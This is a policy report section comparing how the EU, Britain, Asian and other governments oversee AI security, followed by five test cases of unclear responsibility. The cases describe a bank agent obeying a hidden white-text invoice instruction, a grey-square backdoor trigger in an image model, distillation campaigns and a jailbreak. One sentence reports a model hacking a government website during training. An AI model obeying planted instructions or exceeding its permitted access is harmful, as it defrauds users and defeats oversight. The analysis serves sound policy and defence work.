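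Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test it against adversarial attack, report serious incidents, and give "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" to the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's introductory notes say this protection should take account of leaks, unauthorised access and model theft. EU law therefore addresses the theft of weights by anyone, while the US Congress asked the NSA for guidance on defending against foreign states. The notes do not mention distillation, which here means copying a model through its public interface, and a court could reasonably rule either way on whether that is unauthorised access.

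"Adequate" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, which was published in July 2025. A developer that signs it must set a security goal specifying which attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and disloyal employees, and choose measures that meet the goal, such as limiting who can access the model's weights. A developer may comply in other ways, but it has to convince the Commission that they work.

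The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model directly or through outside experts, require the developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

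If the EU's AI Office suspected that too many of a developer's employees could copy a model's weights, it could require the developer to explain its controls and then to change them. No American agency has comparable powers over a private developer's laboratory, and the NSA's centre could only offer to help.

The Commission's first requests included questions about developers' security. A developer that replies with false information risks a fine, so its answers should be more reliable than a voluntary statement. But documents show what a company intends to do, and the AI Office would need skilled inspectors to find out whether the controls work. The office also lacks the secret intelligence that might reveal which laboratory a foreign state is targeting. The Act gives Europe much stronger powers than the United States has, but officials have had only a few months to use them.

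### ENISA and the national cyber agencies

The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) advises the EU's institutions and member countries but does not enforce the AI Act. In 2023 it published a framework of good security practice for AI, which ETSI lists among its sources. ENISA also prepares the EU's cybersecurity certification schemes. Regulators must presume that a high-risk system certified under a suitable scheme meets the parts of Article 15's security requirements that the certificate covers. ENISA could therefore gain real influence over what the article means in practice.

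A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers since September 2026 to report actively exploited flaws in digital products to national response teams and ENISA within 24 hours. The duty covers software sold in Europe but not most services that run purely online, so ENISA might never learn of a flaw in an online chatbot this way.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's national cyber agency, ANSSI, publish much of Europe's practical advice. The BSI falls under the interior ministry, and ANSSI works under the prime minister. Unlike the British and American agencies, neither is part of an intelligence service, so companies may find it easier to report an embarrassing break-in to them. In 2025 the two agencies published joint principles for systems built on language models, advising operators not to trust such a system blindly and to check every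 request it makes for access.

National cybersecurity agencies such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) get their power mainly from ordinary cybersecurity law. The BSI supervises the security of thousands of companies in important sectors under Germany's version of an EU directive called NIS2, so it could question a power company about an AI system that helps to balance the grid. The German government chose a different body, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, as the main enforcer of the EU's AI Act. A company with a poisoned model may have to deal with the BSI about its network and the Federal Network Agency about its product.

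In January 2025 the French government founded INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI. It brings together ANSSI and three other public bodies and has no regulatory powers of its own.

### Five other governments

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures. ETSI has mapped its standard to these guidelines, so a company that follows one can see what it still has to do for the other. The Cybersecurity Act also lets the agency's head set binding rules for the owners of critical computer systems. These rules could cover a bank's or a power company's AI if it ran on one of those systems. A separate AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, does research and testing.

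Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, does much of the government's work on testing models and advises companies on how to test their own. Its main contribution to defending against attacks is a 2024 guide to red-teaming, which explains how a company can plan and carry out an attack on its own AI system and fix the weaknesses it finds. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but it has no fines, so officials rely on publicity and their standing with industry to put pressure on companies.

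The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals-intelligence agency, is the country's main adviser and works mostly by issuing guidance, such as the advice on tokens it led in October 2026. A separate Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, funds research and tests models. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American testing centre. A government bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, leaving Canada without a general AI law.

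Australia likewise keeps its cyber security centre inside its signals intelligence agency, and the centre's main recent work on AI is a guide to AI agents. In November 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute to test models and study their risks. Australia also has unusually strong emergency powers over critical infrastructure. During a serious cyber incident the government can order an operator to act, and as a last resort the signals agency can intervene directly. Those powers would not reach a foreign developer's laboratory. According to The Straits Times, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, and the company that could explain the model's behaviour was in California.

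China has separate rules for particular kinds of AI, an approach the Congressional Research Service attributes partly to national security concerns. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the main set, the 2023 measures on generative AI services. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A national standard sets out how to check training data and test a model's answers. The Chinese word for security also means safety, and many of the tests check for forbidden content, including political content. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to criticise the government therefore counts as a security failure, for which the company is responsible.

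### The network of AI institutes

Ten governments and the institutes they back began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network, which does not include China, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

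The members compare their testing methods and sometimes run tests together. In a 2025 exercise, they tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, cyber risks and leaks of sensitive information. Testing in several languages is useful because a filter that catches a hidden instruction in English may miss the same instruction in Japanese. The network cannot require developers to submit models or members to act on results, so its influence depends on whether governments adopt its methods.

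Britain wants to turn some of this cooperation into policy. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and plans to seek an agreement on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street. His aims include letting independent experts check how developers manage risks. The talks could include China, a major AI developer that belongs to the G20 but not to the network. But they will also need the support of an American administration that dislikes AI regulation.

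The table covers each government's main bodies. In most of these places, data protection and sector regulators can also act when an attack breaks the rules they enforce.

| Government | Who advises | Who tests | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | NCSC | UK AISI, by agreement | ICO and sector regulators, under their existing laws |
| European Union | ENISA; national agencies such as the BSI and ANSSI | AI Office, for general-purpose models; developers, for their own systems | Commission, for general-purpose models; national authorities, for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
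| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | AI safety institute | Cyber Security Agency, for critical systems |
| Japan | Japan AISI | Japan AISI | Nobody under the AI law, which has no fines |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canadian AI Safety Institute | No AI regulator |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | AI safety institute | Government, for critical infrastructure |
| China | National standards bodies | Companies, under official review | Cyberspace Administration |

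## Five test cases where responsibility is unclear

The five cases below apply the US mandates to particular attacks and show where the mandates leave gaps. Each case covers who may act, whom the victim must tell, which agencies can only advise, and what no statute, order or rule settles.

Some gaps exist because no agency has the power to order a necessary action. Others exist because several agencies may act and no rule establishes which of them decides. The rest are due to secrecy, since an answer may exist that the affected companies cannot see. The theft, the bank robbery and the backdoor are hypothetical. The distillation campaigns are real, and the jailbreak case adds hypothetical federal users to a real dispute from June 2026.

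### A foreign state steals a model's weights

Suppose a privately owned company with sixty employees has trained a model that is unusually good at designing proteins. It sells to drug companies and has never had a defence contract. A foreign intelligence service logs in with an engineer's stolen password and copies the weights.

The FBI may investigate, and prosecutors may charge the thieves with economic espionage. Prosecution works best when the thief is in the country, as Linwei Ding was when prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers. Intelligence officers working from abroad will probably never stand trial. The US military's Cyber Command might be able to break into the servers that hold the copy and delete it, but that achieves little if the thieves have another copy.

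The company may not have to report the theft to any federal agency, so officials may learn of it only if the company chooses to tell them. CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents is not yet in force and may not cover the company once it is. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose incidents that matter to investors, but this one isn't listed.

The NSA might also find out first, from intercepted messages. An intelligence directive requires agencies to warn people of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but does not require warnings about the theft of a file. The June memorandum allows the AI Security Center to share intelligence with partner companies, but this company may not be one. The NSA could pass a warning through the FBI, which often notifies victims of break-ins. The NSA might decide not to if the warning would reveal how it had learned of the theft.

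The centre could advise the company on keeping intruders out next time, although its guidance on theft may be classified and nobody at the company has a clearance. No federal agency could order the company to guard its weights better. Export controls would not help much, since the company did not mean to send its weights anywhere. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to model weights, but the Trump administration does not enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

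The main gap is therefore that no agency can require security measures or reports from developers that do not supply the military. Secrecy makes this worse, because the company cannot know whether the NSA would warn it.

In the EU, the AI Office could fine the developer for poor security if the model posed systemic risk. In Britain, the NCSC could offer only advice and technical help, much as the NSA's centre would in the United States.

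### A bank's AI agent pays a thief

In a hypothetical case, an American bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A thief emails an invoice with an instruction hidden in white text, and the agent follows it and sends $400,000 to an account abroad.

Nobody has to decide whether the email was "counter-artificial intelligence" before responding to it. The bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, and the FBI may be able to help freeze it if the bank calls quickly. The bank's federal regulator can later order it to restrict the agent or switch it off, because regulators may stop unsafe banking practices whatever technology is involved.

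Banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a computer incident that seriously disrupts their business, but one stolen payment probably doesn't qualify. The bank must also file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days, to help investigators trace criminals and money. The law forbids the bank to reveal that it has filed the report, but it may tell other banks about the email.

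The October practices on AI agents don't fill this gap. National Law Review reports that the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, but this payment would not count because the agent was following a thief's instruction.

Several bodies can advise, but none of them can make the developer retrain the model. According to Horizon, the Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection shares information about threats with the financial sector and coordinates the sector's response to incidents. CISA and the banks' own information-sharing centre can also issue warnings.

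Banking regulators may have slightly more power over suppliers. The Bank Service Company Act lets them examine companies that do certain work for banks, such as bookkeeping. A company that runs the payments agent may well be covered. The original Act dates from 1962, however, and its list of services leaves it unclear whether the Act covers a developer that only rents out the general-purpose model the agent uses.

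The bank may have to report the same theft to its regulator, the Treasury and the FBI. This overlap is mostly an inconvenience. The more serious problem is that no agency has to find out whether the same email would work at other banks that rent the model.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to report major incidents and lets authorities inspect technology providers that they have designated as critical. Article 15 of the AI Act would probably not apply to an agent that pays suppliers.

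### One backdoor at a defence subcontractor and a hospital

In this hypothetical case, a subcontractor uses a free image-recognition model from a public website to inspect welds on military aircraft parts, and a hospital uses the same model to screen X-rays. A researcher discovers that adding a small grey square to the corner of any image makes the model classify it as normal.

American companies do use free models in this way. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, two House committee chairmen reported in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models had become widespread in the American economy, though their use was hard to track. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from government systems, federal contract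 work and high-risk infrastructure. A homeland security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of civilian agencies' systems, but it doesn't cover private hospitals.

Defence subcontractors that handle sensitive military information generally have 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the Defense Department, and must hand over any malicious software they isolate. The department wrote these rules mainly to deal with stolen documents. It is debatable whether a backdoor that nobody has triggered counts as an incident, or a file of model weights as malicious software.

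The hospital may not have to tell anyone. Federal privacy law requires notice when patients' records are exposed, and this model hasn't exposed any. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but the researcher found the backdoor before it hurt anybody.

The Defense Department could use its contracts to have the model removed. It can also declare a supplier a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026 (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The Food and Drug Administration could order the recall of a commercial X-ray product, but its authority is less clear if the hospital's own staff built the tool from a free model.

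The Commerce Department might be able to ban the model nationwide if its developer were Chinese. It used similar powers in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Those powers depend on a link to a foreign adversary, so they would be of little use against an anonymous volunteer of unknown nationality. A ban also would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

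The subcontractor can expect more help from the NSA's centre than the hospital can. This difference would matter most if a military analyst, rather than an outside researcher, had found the backdoor. The Defense Department might want to keep the trigger secret while it investigated who had planted the backdoor. No public rule sets how long officials may leave the hospital uninformed while its doctors keep relying on the model for X-rays.

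Secrecy is therefore the most dangerous gap in this case. There is also an overlap, since defence and health officials might examine the same file without knowing of each other's work. A narrower problem is that no agency clearly has the power to make a website remove a harmful model when nobody can identify the developer.

Once Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to a high-risk medical product, its maker will have to address poisoned components, but the Act exempts AI used solely for military purposes. Britain's NCSC could warn the hospital and the subcontractor together, but it could not order either to stop using the model.

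### A foreign company distils an American model

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. The companies used resellers with large networks of accounts, and when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day. The same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

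A developer can close suspicious accounts or sue for breach of its terms of service, but it is less clear what law enforcement can do. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November, says that distillation "is not illegal" and is common in other countries too. American developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Opening accounts with stolen payment cards would be fraud, but someone who pays for the answers and then trains a competing model on them may only have broken a contract.

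Officials have treated the matter mainly as foreign policy. In April the White House science office promised to share information with developers and to "explore" ways of holding foreign distillers accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. Commerce officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm promises.

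*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises developers to watch for unusual use, share what they learn, and "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers. That last measure could spoil the answers given to an innocent university that sends thousands of similar questions.

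The advisory shows that the three agencies can agree on a public accusation, but some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The accusation about Fable also leaves a fairly short time for the copying, because Anthropic had switched Fable off for everyone in the second half of June. Moonshot would have had to collect its data before then or in the three weeks before the White House spoke. Neither point shows that the companies are innocent, and the agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish.

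It is also unclear how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

The Commerce Department can already put a company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and the president can freeze foreign companies' assets in a national emergency, but there is no rule on when distillation is serious enough to justify either step. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require officials to identify the attackers within 180 days, publish a list and consider adding them to the Entity List. It would allow the president to impose sanctions but not require it, which leaves room to bargain. A House committee advanced the bill in April. A second bill, introduced in October, would have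 NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Chinese developers have also asked their own regulator where ordinary use ends and organised copying begins.

Victims of distillation have no specific federal duty to report it, and worries about antitrust law may keep them from telling each other. Just Security says that narrow sharing would probably be lawful but that cautious lawyers will slow it down. It recommends a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014. Such a statement would be inexpensive and wouldn't require Congress to act.

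Responsibilities also overlap, since the White House, the Commerce and State Departments, the NSA, CISA and the FBI have all taken part and no document puts one of them in charge.

The EU's AI Office might question the developer about its defences if the AI Act's security duty covers distillation. Britain has no law specifically against distillation. Its NCSC could advise the developer but could not punish the company that copied the model.

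### One jailbreak on classified, civilian and commercial systems

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

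The cause was apparently a jailbreak. Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the safeguards that gave access to the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A fuller copy of the statement, in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), adds that the government had provided only "verbal evidence". Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the secrecy of the order made its account hard to check.

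On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5. He ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required".

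The episode shows that the government can take a commercial model offline within hours, at least if the developer complies. It is much less certain that the government had the legal power to do so. Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members think the department lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the court may have little left to decide now that the controls have ended.

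In a hypothetical case, one jailbreak works on a model used by an intelligence agency, the Agriculture Department and thousands of companies. The NSA's director could order the intelligence agency to disconnect the model, and the homeland security secretary could order the Agriculture Department to do the same. For the commercial version, Lutnick could try sending another letter.

They might reasonably reach different decisions. Everyone on the classified network has a security clearance, so the jailbreak is dangerous there mainly if an employee is disloyal or an intruder takes over an account. On the commercial service, anyone with a subscription could try it. But an order to disconnect civilian systems would probably leak, and attackers would start looking for the jailbreak before the developer had retrained the model. No text specifies which official decides the timing, and the Super Intelligence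 Force could only recommend an answer.

The person who finds the jailbreak doesn't have to tell any of them either. In June the news seems to have reached officials because one company had the right contacts. CAISI could test the jailbreak and the NSA's centre could advise the developer, but neither could order the developer to fix it. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Such a law could replace the doubtful use of export controls with an open procedure.

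Secrecy would still make it hard for companies to prepare. Anthropic said that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, the government could send any leading developer the same kind of letter. None of them knows how serious a jailbreak has to be to prompt one. Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could reduce the uncertainty by explaining the threat and what a company must do to have the restrictions lifted.

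The EU's AI Office could use its powers under a public law to order the developer to reduce the risk or, if necessary, withdraw the model from Europe. Britain's new AI Cabinet Committee could settle a dispute between ministers about government systems but could not order the developer to withdraw the model.

### The gaps by kind

Congress would have to grant most of the missing powers. The president could settle many of the overlaps by order, and officials could reduce some of the secrecy by publishing their rules without revealing their sources.

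| Case | Missing power or rule | Overlap | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | No agency can require a developer without federal contracts to secure its weights, and it may not have to report a theft | Minor: the FBI and the NSA may both hold evidence | The developer cannot know whether the NSA would warn it |
| Bank's AI agent | No agency must check other banks that use the model or can order the developer to fix it | The regulator, the Treasury and the FBI may all need the same facts | Minor: the bank may not reveal its suspicious-activity report |
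| Backdoored download | No clear power to have an anonymous developer's model taken down | Defence and health officials may examine the same file separately | The Defense Department may keep the trigger from the hospital |
| Distillation | No federal definition, and no rule on when sanctions should follow | Several agencies act and none is in charge | The public cannot check much of the evidence against the companies |
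| Shared jailbreak | No clear power to make a developer fix or withdraw a model | Several officials can restrict use, and none decides the timing | Developers do not know what would trigger another order |
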